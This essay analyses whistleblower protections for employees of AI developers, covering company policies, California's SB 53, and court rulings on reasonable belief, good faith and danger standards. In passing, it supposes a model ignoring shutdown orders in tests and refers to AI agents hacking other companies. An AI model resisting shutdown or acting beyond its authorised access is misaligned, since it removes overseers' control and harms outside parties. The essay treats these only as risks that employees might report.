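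But OpenAI defines good faith as "a reasonable belief" that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed." So it gives a reasonable-belief test the name of the looser test. The test is still easy to meet, since the engineer only has to reasonably believe that someone should look at the problem again. OpenAI also says it does not protect concerns the person knows to be false or misleading. Someone whose concern is sincere but unreasonable fits neither description, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it would treat her.

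OpenAI's whistleblowing policy allows staff to go to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first. The policy lists media leaks as misconduct, although OpenAI acknowledges in an appendix for the European Union that the law there sometimes protects public disclosure. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the policy, which had grown from 3 pages to 13, the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company.

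Anthropic took a narrower approach in December 2025, when it published a policy for reporting suspected noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial for this reason. An employee who thought the plan itself was too weak would have no noncompliance to report. Anthropic also revises the plan often. The first version dates from September 2023, and the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. If the company removes a commitment, employees can no longer report a breach of it under this policy. Stelling and colleagues found that some AI companies' safety commitments appeared to have weakened over time without clear justification.

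According to AIWI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, though some fragments were available. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that Alphabet's code of conduct applied to Google DeepMind's staff and that Meta's code referred to a whistleblowing policy.

An unpublished policy can still be good. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025) gave Google an average score of 4.9, slightly ahead of OpenAI at 4.8 and Anthropic at 4.7. Meta got 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Google scored 10 for its information about external reporting but only 2 for making the policy easily accessible. These scores predate OpenAI's longer policy and the text Anthropic published in December.

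### A promise is not a right

If OpenAI punished the engineer for her concern, she might have no way to enforce the policy. According to AIWI, an internal policy creates legally enforceable rights only if it explicitly says so and the employment contract does not disclaim them. American technology companies' contracts usually preserve the power to dismiss employees at will. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy that would make its promises enforceable beyond what statutes already require. In *AI Companies*, a campaign for publishing these policies, AIWI asks companies to state clearly that employees have individually enforceable rights.

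Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* makes the same criticism of voluntary commitments in general. The criticism also applies to the Right to Warn letter, because its signatories addressed their four principles to companies. A company could accept all four and still leave its employees with no legal claim.

The company also decides whether it has kept its promise. OpenAI's Compliance team reviews safety concerns with experts and may conclude that the right people are already making the decision. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, and AIWI found no way to appeal the outcome.

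The promise is still worth something. It covers contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. It also forbids subtle retaliation, such as intentionally isolating someone. That could matter to someone like the insider who told AIWI anonymously that they expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels. A manager who breaks the policy can face discipline, and a jury that heard about the policy might find the company's excuses harder to believe. But these benefits depend partly on the company's goodwill, which a whistleblower may have lost.

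### Separating the subject from the belief

The broadest position would protect reports about more kinds of risk and lower the standard that an employee's belief must meet. A legislature could make either change without the other.

| Rule | What the employee may report | What she must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn letter | Any "risk-related concern" | No test stated |
| OpenAI's policy, for safety concerns | Any risk of harm to customers, third parties or society | Reasonable belief that the concern needs further attention |
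| Illinois Whistleblower Act, for dangers | A substantial and specific danger | Good-faith belief |
| SB 53's anonymous internal channel | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Good-faith belief |
| SB 53's ban on retaliation | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Reasonable cause to believe |

Booth notes that SB 53 uses good faith only for the anonymous channel that large developers must provide. A covered employee with an honest but poorly supported fear may use the channel, but if the company identifies her, the ban on retaliation protects her only if she had reasonable cause. Her main protection is therefore her anonymity, which may not last long if only four people saw the test results. In *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative had asked legislators to go further than reasonable cause and explicitly protect good-faith reports,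 even if the risk later turned out to be below the threshold.

### Objections to the broad position

Employers can object to a good-faith standard because they can rarely prove that an employee is lying about her own fears. A researcher who expects to be fired for poor work could send his manager a safety warning the day before. If the law protected every kind of risk concern, he could easily find one to raise. In California, the burden of proof might then shift to the company.

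Bad performance reviews from before the warning could supply that proof, and a statute could exclude knowingly false reports, as OpenAI's policy does. These safeguards would limit the abuse but not prevent it, because an employer with little documentation may prefer to settle. Lessig has said that when insiders will give up $2 million for the freedom to speak, people should want to know what they have to say. Kokotajlo's willingness to give up that much is a good reason to listen to him, but a warning from an employee who gives up nothing is weaker evidence of sincerity.

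A good-faith test can also hurt honest employees if a court takes it to require a good motive. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that companies sometimes dispute whether a source is a whistleblower or "merely a disgruntled employee." A person can be both, so a legislature that chose this test should define good faith as honest belief. An employee with a grudge would then still be protected for giving an accurate warning.

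A harder objection to answer is that the broad position would turn ordinary policy disagreements into protected disclosures. *More on SB 53*, a critical essay, suggests that AI bills contain so many whistleblower provisions because the major labs have always seen their work as transformational and potentially catastrophic, and this attitude has shaped employee activism. At such a company, almost any argument about strategy can also be an argument about risk. An employee might object to a release date, a military contract or a price only rich customers can afford, and the signatories' list of risks covers all three.

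Supporters can reply that protecting a concern doesn't give the employee a veto, because the company can still hear her out, release the product and reassign her for legitimate reasons. OpenAI already invites concerns this broad, while telling staff that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong if the decision was well-intentioned, soundly reasoned and properly debated. But OpenAI can judge for itself, case by case, whether a concern is only a disagreement, whereas a court would have to judge this under a statute. A manager who removed someone for endlessly reopening a settled decision might then have to defend the removal against a claim of retaliation. This is a strong reason for the law to require that a concern be serious to some degree, even if companies promise broader protection.

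Companies also fear losing their secrets. When OpenAI (2026) announced its revised policy, it distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It cited national security as a reason to keep forbidding employees to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures. The signatories accepted much of this, since their third principle lets employees speak to the public only if they appropriately protect trade secrets. It would not allow someone to publish model weights to prove that a model was dangerous.

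Their fourth principle is riskier because it covers confidential information without repeating the limit on trade secrets. It also doesn't explain when a process has "failed." If a process fails whenever the company hears a concern and disagrees, anyone who loses an internal argument could publish the evidence, and nobody can take back a published secret. The requirement for an adequate process is also hard for companies to meet. OpenAI's anonymous line goes to its own Compliance team, which decides whether to involve the board, and the policy does not offer the independent expert organization that the signatories wanted. By their standard, OpenAI's employees could arguably still go straight to the public.

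A legislature could adopt the third principle without the fourth. That might have helped the safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the fall of 2026. METR, the nonprofit at the center of Korbak's account, looks like the kind of independent expert organization the signatories had in mind, but it is not an outside authority under OpenAI's policy. If the third principle were law, a dispute over what Korbak told METR would depend largely on whether he had revealed trade secrets. A court could settle that by reading the messages, if they still exist.

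## What "reasonable belief" has meant in court

Most of the laws and bills discussed so far protect an employee only if her belief was reasonable. Judges have spent decades deciding what that means, in disputes about fraud, harassment, unequal pay and college courses on an Air Force base. A judge hearing an AI case would start from those rulings.

Suppose an engineer at a large AI developer sees a slide showing that the company's newest model scored 62 percent on a test of how well it helps people make biological weapons. In its published framework, the company promises not to release any model that scores above 50 percent with its safeguards on. The model went on sale last week, so she writes to California's attorney general that the company has broken its framework, and therefore SB 53. The company fires her. But she had misread the slide. The testers had removed the safeguards from one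 copy of the model to learn what it could do without them, and that copy scored 62 percent, while the version on sale scored 4 percent.

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects the engineer only if she actually believed what she wrote and a comparable person could have believed it too. Her belief must also be about a violation of law, whereas under the danger standard it would have to be about a danger. She was wrong about a fact, but she could instead have read the slide correctly and misunderstood the framework, or understood both and overestimated the harm the model could do.

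### What she believed and what others could have believed

The fullest American account of the test is *Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011), a decision by the U.S. Department of Labor's Administrative Review Board. It concerned the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees of public companies who report certain kinds of fraud and breaches of securities rules. Two employees of Parexel, which runs drug trials, said the company had fired them for reporting false clinical data. An administrative law judge dismissed their complaints without a hearing, and the Board revived them.

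The Board divided reasonable belief into a subjective part and an objective part. The subjective part requires that the employee actually believed the conduct broke the law, which excludes someone who invents a safety worry the day before his dismissal. The employee's education and sophistication matter even here, presumably because an expert who makes an absurd claim may not have believed it. The employee has to prove that he more likely than not held the belief, so the employer doesn't have to prove that he made it up.

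Employers sometimes dispute both parts at once. In *Vatalaro v. County of Sacramento*, a California Court of Appeal case, a woman said the county had retaliated against her for reporting that she was working below her job classification. The county argued that she could not show a reasonable belief, "or any belief at all," that she had revealed a violation.

The objective part depends on what a reasonable person with the employee's training and experience would have believed in the same circumstances. More training can therefore make the test harder to meet. The Board cited an earlier case, also involving Parexel, in which a court found it reasonable for an employee with limited education to rely on what the company had told him. The court added that a higher standard might be appropriate for a legal expert, for example.

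An employee does not have to explain in her report why her belief is reasonable. The engineer's letter could be two sentences long, although a fuller one would give her better evidence later. Under Sarbanes-Oxley she may also report a violation that hasn't happened yet, if she reasonably believes, based on facts she knows, that it is likely. This matters for AI because a warning is most useful before the release.

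The Board also thought that judges should rarely reject these claims at the start, because reasonableness usually depends on disputed facts. At a hearing, the engineer could call colleagues to testify that the slide had confused them too, but she would lose that chance if a judge dismissed her complaint based only on the written filings.

### Mistakes about the law

Employees are often right about what happened but wrong about whether it was illegal. American courts have treated this mistake quite differently from case to case.

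The best-known strict decision is the Supreme Court's *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), a case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bars employers from punishing employees for opposing unlawful discrimination. In 1994 Shirley Breeden met with her male supervisor and another male employee to review reports on four job applicants, according to Gordon Feinblatt's *The Supreme Court Clarifies Standards for Sexual Harassment and Retaliation Claims*. One report quoted a sexually explicit remark by an applicant. The supervisor read it aloud, and the two men laughed. Breeden later told him she was offended. She said he then treated her harshly, and a month later she was moved to a job with much less authority, according to Fox News' *high court unanimously rejects sex harassment case*.

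The federal appeals court had ruled that the remark was not unlawful harassment but that Breeden could reasonably have thought it was. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that no reasonable person could have believed this single incident violated Title VII. The justices did not decide whether Title VII protects reasonable mistakes about the law, because they thought Breeden would lose even if it did.

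In its summary *High Court Raises Bar for Employee Retaliation Claims*, the law firm Thompson Coe concludes from the case that courts should compare the employee's allegation with the legal standards, whatever the employee sincerely believed. This is a harsh test, because it assumes that a reasonable person knows considerably more law than most employees do. Most don't know harassment law and might honestly think that one offhand comment breaks it.

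In December 2025, a California appeals court was more forgiving in *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*. Manuel Contreras, a forklift driver, discovered that coworkers doing similar jobs earned more than he did. A deputy labor commissioner told him that the company might be violating the state's Equal Pay Act. He then printed seven pages of official questions and answers about the act and showed them to coworkers at work. The company fired him.

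Contreras's facts were correct, but the act forbids unequal pay only on grounds of sex, race or ethnicity, and he admitted at trial that none of these explained the difference. The jury still found for him. The trial judge overturned the verdict on the whistleblowing claim, and the appeals court restored it, according to Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California*. The appeals judges said that their legal training led them to the correct reading of the document, but that a layperson could easily have misread it as he did. Contreras had a tenth-grade education, the National Law Review notes. Ettinger (2025), in *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*, says the rule requires a reasonable belief but not a legally correct one.

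The two decisions interpret different statutes, so they don't formally conflict. Contreras also had an official's opinion and a government document to support his belief, whereas Breeden relied mainly on the incident itself. But much of the difference comes from who decided whether the belief was reasonable. The justices decided this themselves in *Breeden*, while the judges in *Contreras* left it to a jury, and Manatt quotes them as accepting that "one could reach a different conclusion." An employee who gets her case to a jury therefore has an advantage, particularly when her mistake is one that ordinary people would make.

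The California court still required an employee to have some legal basis for her suspicion, and she cannot rely on a law that doesn't exist. A vague feeling that there must be a rule against releasing dangerous models would not be enough.

Even with that limit, *Contreras* makes the violation standard somewhat broader than it looks. Section 1102.5 could protect a report by the biological-weapon tester whose company was candid about its results and broke no law, if she had read a summary of SB 53, wrongly concluded that it banned the release, and heard from someone in the attorney general's office that she might be right. If she had instead learned from a good lawyer that the release was legal, she would have no such protection, because she would no longer believe it was a violation, even though her warning would be just as valuable to the state. It seems perverse for an employee to lose her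 protection by learning what the law is, but this follows from protecting only beliefs about lawbreaking.

### How closely the report must match the statute

For several years, employees seeking protection under Sarbanes-Oxley also had to show that their reports related "definitively and specifically" to one of the laws listed in the act. The U.S. Department of Labor's review board traced those words to court decisions on the Energy Reorganization Act, which protects nuclear workers who take certain listed actions, such as reporting a violation, or "any other action" to carry out the act's purposes. That last phrase could cover nearly anything, so the courts limited it to actions that definitively and specifically concerned safety.

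In 2006 the Board applied the same limit to Sarbanes-Oxley, which has no such catch-all. The judge in *Sylvester* then relied on that limit to rule against the Parexel employees. They had reported false clinical data within the company without mentioning fraud, shareholders, securities or Sarbanes-Oxley, and he dismissed their beliefs about how the data related to those subjects as irrelevant.

The Board abandoned the test in 2011. Congress had already listed the relevant laws and required only a reasonable belief that someone had broken one of them, so the statute had no vague phrase for the test to narrow. The Board also ruled that an employee need not show the elements of fraud, such as intent, importance to investors or financial loss. Someone suing over the fraud itself may have to prove those elements, but an employee usually can't. She still has to report something more than trivial.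 A federal appeals judge wrote in *Jeffrey Wiest v. Thomas Lynch* that the Board had evidently found the older test too strict.

The ruling helps employees who describe a problem in technical language. If the engineer had written only that "the unsafe version shipped," without naming SB 53, a judge following *Sylvester* would consider what she believed about the release, not whether she had cited the right law. California courts can read section 1102.5 differently, but *Contreras* also focuses on whether the belief is reasonable.

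*Sylvester* would help less with the danger standard. The Board removed a requirement that judges had added to the act, but the word "specific" appears in the standard itself, "substantial and specific danger," so a court has to give it some meaning.

The decision could still matter a great deal if Congress passes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. That bill uses the phrase "reasonably believes," and complaints under it would go to the Department of Labor, as Sarbanes-Oxley complaints do. But the Board's reading would not bind federal judges, who no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute since a 2024 Supreme Court decision.

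### What the employee could easily have found out

A test based only on what the employee knew would let her avoid any fact that might reassure her and then point out that she didn't know it. The leading decision on this problem is the Federal Circuit's *Lachance v. White* (1999), about a civilian who ran education programs at Nellis Air Force Base.

In 1992 the Air Force was introducing quality standards for colleges that taught on its bases. John White told a meeting of officials and college representatives that the standards were too burdensome and would reduce what airmen could study. The Air Force lost confidence in his support for the program and moved him to another job. He said he had been exposing "gross mismanagement," which federal employees may report under the same section that protects warnings of a substantial and specific danger.

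The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears such cases, accepted his claim because he knew the program well and others in similar jobs shared his view. The Federal Circuit ruled that this was not enough. A judge must consider whether a disinterested observer with knowledge of the essential facts "known to and readily ascertainable ..." could reasonably reach the employee's conclusion. Colleagues' agreement may be relevant, but it can't by itself show that the belief was reasonable, since a whole office can share the same mistake or grievance.

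This requirement is sensible as long as judges interpret "readily ascertainable" narrowly. An employee should be expected to open a file on her own computer, but not to run her own investigation, which would take time and could alert the people she suspects.

White's case returned to the Federal Circuit five years later, and he lost (*White v. Department of the Air Force*, 2004). The judges held that a lawful policy counts as gross mismanagement only if reasonable people could not debate whether it was a mistake. White knew of 22 letters of complaint from 13 colleges, but at least 50 colleges took part in the program, and some of the letters objected only to particular requirements. His lawyer conceded that reasonable people could disagree about the program.

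Applying that rule to AI would defeat many warnings, because experts disagree about most of the serious risks. However, the judges limited it to disputes about policy and said explicitly that it does not apply to alleged violations of law, where a belief can be reasonable even if the violation is debatable. They did not have to decide whether it applies when an employee warns of a danger. The statute lists danger separately from mismanagement, and whether a model can help someone make a weapon is more a question of fact than of policy. But the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, and a company could argue that its response was a policy choice about which reasonable people differ. This is another reason to remove those words from the bill.

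The ruling also helps employees, because it stops either side from arguing with hindsight. The judges disregarded reports written after White spoke, except where they reflected information he could already have had. If a company tests its model again in March and finds it harmless, that doesn't make a January warning unreasonable. Equally, an employee who predicted that OpenAI's agents would hack other companies could not rely on the hack to prove that her prediction was reasonable, and would need to use the evidence she had when she made it.

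Some supporters of whistleblowers think *Lachance* did serious damage. Testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee says that the board ruled against whistleblowers in 25 of the 27 cases it decided on the merits after the ruling. It also counts one win and 84 losses for whistleblowers between 1994 and September 2003. These numbers come from an advocate of stronger protection and don't show how many of the claims were good. The longer count also starts five years before *Lachance*, so the decision can't explain all of the losses.

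The 1999 opinion was also unusually sympathetic to managers. It presumed that officials do their jobs properly unless an employee had "irrefragable" proof otherwise, meaning proof that nobody can refute. The Federal Circuit dropped that demand for irrefragable proof in 2004, and no such presumption protects the managers of a private AI company. In 2012 Congress wrote the disinterested-observer test into the federal statute, applied it to disclosures about dangers as well as mismanagement, and provided that an employee's motive does not disqualify her disclosure.

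### Good faith in Britain and the European Union

British law distinguished honesty, reasonableness and motive more clearly than American law did, although the courts and Parliament took about fifteen years to work out how much each should matter. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 originally required most whistleblowers both to hold a reasonable belief and to act in good faith.

The Court of Appeal dealt with mistaken beliefs in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007). A lecturer reported that a predecessor had told Muslim students he hoped London would suffer an attack like September 11. The lecturer thought this was the crime of inciting racial hatred. The lower tribunals rejected his claim because he had described, at most, incitement to religious hatred, which was not then a crime. The Court of Appeal reinstated the claim, holding that a belief can be both wrong and reasonable,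 and that few employees know the details of criminal law. Contreras won on much the same reasoning eighteen years later.

The law also required good faith, and in *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004) the Court of Appeal decided that this meant more than honesty. An employee who reasonably believed her allegations could still lose her protection if she acted mainly from an ulterior motive, such as hostility toward her manager. Employers therefore had a reason to investigate a whistleblower's motives instead of her evidence.

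In 2013, Parliament removed the requirement that a worker act in good faith to win, though a tribunal may reduce her compensation by up to 25 percent if she acted in bad faith. Parliament instead required her to reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest, mainly to exclude purely private disputes about a worker's own contract.

The Court of Appeal interpreted the new requirement in *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017). A director at a firm of estate agents alleged that the firm had misstated its accounts by millions of pounds, which reduced the commission of about 100 senior managers, including his own. He was mostly worried about his own pay. The judges held that he could still reasonably believe the disclosure was in the public interest, and that this didn't have to be his main reason for making it. They considered how many people the alleged wrongdoing affected,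 how serious it was, whether it was deliberate, and who was responsible. A credible warning that an AI model could injure strangers would easily meet the public interest requirement.

The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive leads to a similar result without reducing anyone's compensation. According to its preamble, an employee who makes an honest mistake should keep her protection under the "reasonable grounds" test, and her motives should not matter. The Directive does not protect someone who knowingly reports false information, and it requires member states to provide penalties for such reports.

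### Careless honesty and well-informed resentment

An employee can act in good faith without having a reasonable belief. The California judges said that section 1102.5 does not protect employees who "unreasonably believe" they are reporting a violation, however honest they are. The senators behind Sarbanes-Oxley said that it would cover "all good faith and reasonable reporting of fraud," presumably using both terms because they meant two things. Still, people often use "good faith" to mean reasonable belief. CalChamber's *Good Faith Mistake in the Law Still Supports Employee's Retaliation Claim* does this in its headline about *Contreras*, although the article gives the test as reasonable belief. OpenAI's internal policy defines one as the other.

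The difference matters most for two kinds of employee. The first is honest but careless, and reports an alarming number without opening the file that would explain it. The second resents being passed over for promotion and wants to see her manager in trouble, but she has read every test log and reports them accurately.

| Rule | Honest but careless | Resentful but well informed |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith, meaning honest belief | Protected | Protected |
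| Good faith, meaning a proper motive | Protected | Unprotected if the grudge is her main motive |
| Reasonable belief, as in section 1102.5 and Sarbanes-Oxley | Usually unprotected | Protected |
| Disinterested observer, for US federal employees | Unprotected if an easy check would have corrected her | Protected |
| British law before 2013 | Usually unprotected | Unprotected if the grudge is her main motive |
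| British law since 2013 | Usually unprotected | Protected, but may lose up to 25 percent of her compensation |
| EU Directive | Usually unprotected | Protected |

An advocate who tells employees that the law protects anyone acting in good faith could therefore mislead both of them. The careless employee may report too soon because she thinks sincerity is enough. The resentful one may keep quiet because she knows her motives are bad, and her silence is probably the greater loss because her information is accurate.

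A grudge can still hurt her case by making a judge doubt her account of what she believed. The Federal Circuit said in 1999 that it expected the board to consider "personal bias or self-interestedness." Considering bias is fair if it affected how she read the evidence, but not if the evidence is plainly alarming and she merely enjoyed reporting it.

Carelessness doesn't always defeat a claim, because the objective part of the test concerns whether the belief was reasonable, and a hasty employee can arrive at the same belief as a careful one. Suppose an employee reports an alarming number without opening a log that might have explained it. If the log would have left the number unexplained, the company would struggle to argue that her haste mattered.

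### The misread test score

The engineer who misread the slide could win or lose depending on her background and what she could have checked. Suppose she builds the company's website and has never run a safety test. The slide gives only the model's name and the score, and she can't open the folder with the full results. Someone with her training could easily assume that a score under the model's name describes the model on sale. A California jury would probably find her belief reasonable, much as the jury in *Contreras* did.

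Now suppose she runs these tests every month. She knows her team always tests a copy without safeguards, so an unlabeled score should make her wonder which copy it describes. If the first line of the log identifies the copy and she could have opened the log in ten seconds, she would probably lose. The phrase "readily ascertainable" comes from the law on federal employees, and California courts don't have to adopt it. But the company's lawyer would still ask her why she didn't look, and she would need a good answer.

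She might have a reasonable belief if the log did not identify the copy, or if she had asked her manager and been told that the score was for the launch version. An expert who checks the available records and gets a wrong answer from the company has a stronger case than a novice who checks nothing. The company could not fairly rely on a record that it had kept from her.

An engineer who opens restricted files to confirm her concern may give her employer a separate reason to dismiss her. OpenAI's complaint against Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers it fired, concerned her access to an executive's email. Courts should therefore not count a record as readily ascertainable if an employee would have to break a rule to see it.

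If a colleague explains the slide to her the day after she writes to the attorney general, her letter keeps whatever protection it had, because protection depends on what she reasonably believed when she sent it. But if she sends the same accusation to a second agency a week later, the law doesn't protect that letter, because she no longer believes the accusation.

Suppose instead that the 62 percent did describe the model on sale, but an exception deep in the framework allowed the release. Her mistake is then about the company's legal duties. Her expertise is in testing models, so a jury could treat her much as it would any other layperson reading a vague corporate document. A colleague who had helped write the framework would find the same mistake harder to explain.

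Finally, she might be right about the score and know that the release was lawful, but overestimate what a criminal could do with the model's answers. Section 1102.5 would not help her, because she didn't think anyone had broken the law. Under the danger standard, her claim would depend on whether someone with her training could reasonably think that 62 percent on a written test meant a real danger outside the laboratory. Neither a biologist nor a software engineer could learn from the company's records whether the danger was real, but a court could expect more of the biologist, because a biologist would know more about how much practical skill the work requires.

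## Whether belief in an unlikely, unprecedented disaster can be reasonable

Suppose a biologist at the same company sees the 62 percent score and thinks there is a 1-in-200 chance that someone will use the model to kill thousands of people. No AI system has caused a disaster of this kind, so she has no past cases to support her estimate. Her employer could argue that it is unreasonable to believe in a disaster that she expects not to happen.

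The employee believes that the chance of a disaster is high enough for someone to act, not that the disaster will happen. Similarly, a person who stops a game of Russian roulette doesn't have to think that the next chamber is loaded. A belief that something has a small chance of happening can be reasonable if the person has good grounds for that estimate. It is hard to decide what counts as good grounds when nothing similar has happened before.

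### Size, probability and evidence

A warning about a disaster depends on how large the harm would be, how likely it is, and how strong the evidence for that likelihood is. The last two are easy to confuse. Suppose two testers each report a 2 percent chance that a model will ignore an order to shut down. One saw ten failures in 500 trials, and the other is relying on intuition. They give the same probability, but only the first has much evidence for it.

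Whistleblower laws use different words for the size of a danger, its probability and the evidence for it, and some barely mention probability. For example, the railroad statute, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) cites as a precedent, covers any "hazardous safety or security condition."

| Law | Size of the harm | Probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
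| SB 53 | "more than 50" deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "foreseeable and material" | "reasonable cause to believe" |
| Federal Whistleblower Protection Act | "substantial" | "specific," as courts interpret it | Reasonable belief |
| Federal Railroad Safety Act | "hazardous" | "hazardous" | Good faith |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Danger to anyone's health or safety | "likely" to be endangered | Reasonable belief |

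SB 53 sets no probability threshold for a "foreseeable and material" risk. "Foreseeable" presumably means that people could anticipate the harm, even if it has never happened before, and "material" presumably excludes tiny chances. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that such a risk exists, so she doesn't need to think the catastrophe will probably occur.

She may still struggle to show reasonable cause. The Institute for Law & AI says it is extremely difficult to determine the exact harm when risks are "novel and probabilistic." The biologist's estimate shows why. She might reach it by multiplying three numbers:

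- a 50 percent chance that a user gets past the safeguards, which she measured in tests
- a 10 percent chance that a capable person who wants to kill people tries, which she guessed
- a 10 percent chance that the model's help makes the difference between failure and success, which she also guessed

Together these give 0.5 percent, or 1 in 200. If both guesses are three times too high, the result is about 0.06 percent. If both are three times too low, it is 4.5 percent. She has good evidence for the first number but weak evidence for the other two, and her company's records can't strengthen that weak evidence.

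### Teresa Chambers and the Park Police

John White lost his whistleblower case in 2004 because reasonable people could differ about the policy he criticized. In the 2008 case of Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, the Federal Circuit decided that this rule does not apply to warnings of danger.

In November 2003 Chambers told a Washington Post reporter that she had too few officers to keep the public safe, and she told a congressional staffer much the same. The Interior Department put her on leave three days after the article appeared and fired her the following July. The Merit Systems Protection Board rejected her whistleblowing claim because it saw a policy disagreement on which reasonable people could differ. The Federal Circuit sent the case back in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). It accepted that any police budget decision could be said to create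 some risk to the public, but reasoned that Congress had listed danger separately from mismanagement, so an employee could disagree with a policy and also reveal a danger resulting from it. The same reasoning would help an employee of an AI company that calls a model release a business decision.

The judges then listed factors for deciding whether a danger is "substantial and specific":

1. How likely is the harm?
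2. When might it occur?
3. What would its consequences be?

Likelihood and timing affect whether the danger is specific, and the consequences affect whether it is substantial. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not qualify, and a harm expected soon should qualify much more readily than one in the distant future.

In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit applied these factors to Chambers's remarks about the Baltimore-Washington Parkway. She had said that accidents there were rising and that only two officers often patrolled the road, half the recommended number. The court held that this disclosure was protected, since she had identified the harm and its cause, and the harm was certain because it had already happened. Her expertise in public safety also helped show that her belief was reasonable. However, the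 court did not protect her statement that she had asked for $8 million more for the next year, because a budget figure by itself reveals no danger.

Chambers had also said that there were too few officers to protect the city's green spaces. This is closer to what a worried AI employee might say about a safety team, but the judges didn't rule on it, and the two members of the Merit Systems Protection Board had disagreed about it. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the board ordered the department to cancel her dismissal, six and a half years after she was fired.

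### Warnings about harm that has not happened

Employees who warn only about the future have a harder time than Chambers, who could point to accidents that had already occurred. In 2008 the Federal Circuit cited its own 1999 ruling in *Herman v. Department of Justice*, which held that a danger "only potentially arising in the future" doesn't count. The court also quoted *Sazinski v. Department of Housing and Urban Development* (1997), in which the board excluded any "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that involves no particular person or thing.

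The judges can't have meant the sentence from *Herman* literally, because it would exclude nearly every warning, since people usually warn about things that haven't happened yet. In 2010 the Federal Circuit explained that successful employees had shown either past harm or "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm." Two of its four examples involved workers whom toxic missile residue or sandblasting had already made ill, and the other two are more relevant to AI risk.

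One was an Army employee who designed body armor. He complained that real antipersonnel mines were much more powerful than the ones he had been told to design for, so soldiers who relied on the armor could be killed or maimed. The board protected his complaint. He didn't have to wait for a soldier to die, because he could compare the design with the mines. An AI tester who shows that her company's safeguards stop only clumsy attackers is making a similar comparison.

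The other worked for an agency that transports nuclear weapons. She objected to a plan to put people without the right education and experience in charge of safety management. Her detailed account of the risks was enough to let her case go ahead, though that is a lesser result than a ruling that the disclosure was protected. Her case is probably the closest to a warning about catastrophic AI risk, because a nuclear accident in transit would be very unlikely and very destructive.

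The size of the harm is rarely the problem under this test. In a hospital security case, the Merit Systems Protection Board found that possible bodily injury to staff was serious enough to be "substantial," without requiring an estimate of whether more than 50 people might be hurt. The employee had listed specific security failures and connected them to at least two incidents in which patients had threatened medical staff.

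A 0.5 percent chance sounds improbable, which weakens the biologist's case. If likelihood is a separate requirement, her warning fails however many people might die, but if judges weigh the factors together, the deaths of thousands could make up for a low probability. The opinions support both readings. They call these considerations "factors," which suggests weighing. But they also connect likelihood to "specific" and consequences to "substantial," and the statute requires the danger to be both, which suggests that likelihood is a separate requirement.

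The weighing approach is better, as the example of nuclear power shows. A 1978 Senate report, which the judges quoted, says the law should protect a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains in general that the agency does too little for the environment. The senators wrote this a year before the Three Mile Island accident, so they evidently didn't think the engineer had to wait for a disaster.

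Her warning might also concern a very small probability. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that reactor designs must keep the expected frequency of a large core meltdown below one in 10,000 years. Suppose the engineer calculates that a reactor's true figure is one in 1,000 years. The reactor has a 97 percent chance of running for the next 30 years without a meltdown, but the regulator plainly needs her warning, and she can show that the risk is ten times the limit. AI employees can't make a similar comparison, because nobody has set an official limit on the acceptable risk of catastrophe.

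### When is a warning worth giving?

A simple calculation shows why a small chance can be enough. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. A warning gains *B* if the danger is real and costs *C* if it is not. On average the warning is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, which is positive when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a true warning does as much good as a false one does harm, the employee should warn only when the danger is more likely than not. If the good is 99 times the harm, she should warn at any probability above 1 percent.

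Now suppose the disaster the biologist fears would kill 10,000 people, and a timely warning would let officials prevent a tenth of those deaths, so *B* is 1,000 lives. Suppose also that a false warning would delay a useful medical product and do as much harm as losing two lives, so *C* is 2. The threshold is 2 divided by 1,002, or about 0.2 percent. Her estimate of 0.5 percent is above it, and her warning would save a net of about three lives on average.

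A colleague of the biologist might know for certain that a product will kill 49 people and seriously injure nobody else. The biologist's risk amounts to 50 expected deaths (0.5 percent of 10,000), so the two dangers are almost equally bad by this measure. If a warning would again prevent a tenth of the deaths, the colleague's warning is worth 4.9 lives. It is worth more than the biologist's because it can't turn out to be false.

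The law could treat the two warnings very differently. Under SB 53, the certain deaths of 49 people don't meet the casualty threshold, but a 0.5 percent chance of 10,000 deaths does if that chance is "material." Under the *Chambers* factors, the 49 certain deaths are an obvious case for protection, but a judge might dismiss the 0.5 percent chance as speculative. Neither test multiplies the number of deaths by their probability, though that is the natural way to compare these dangers.

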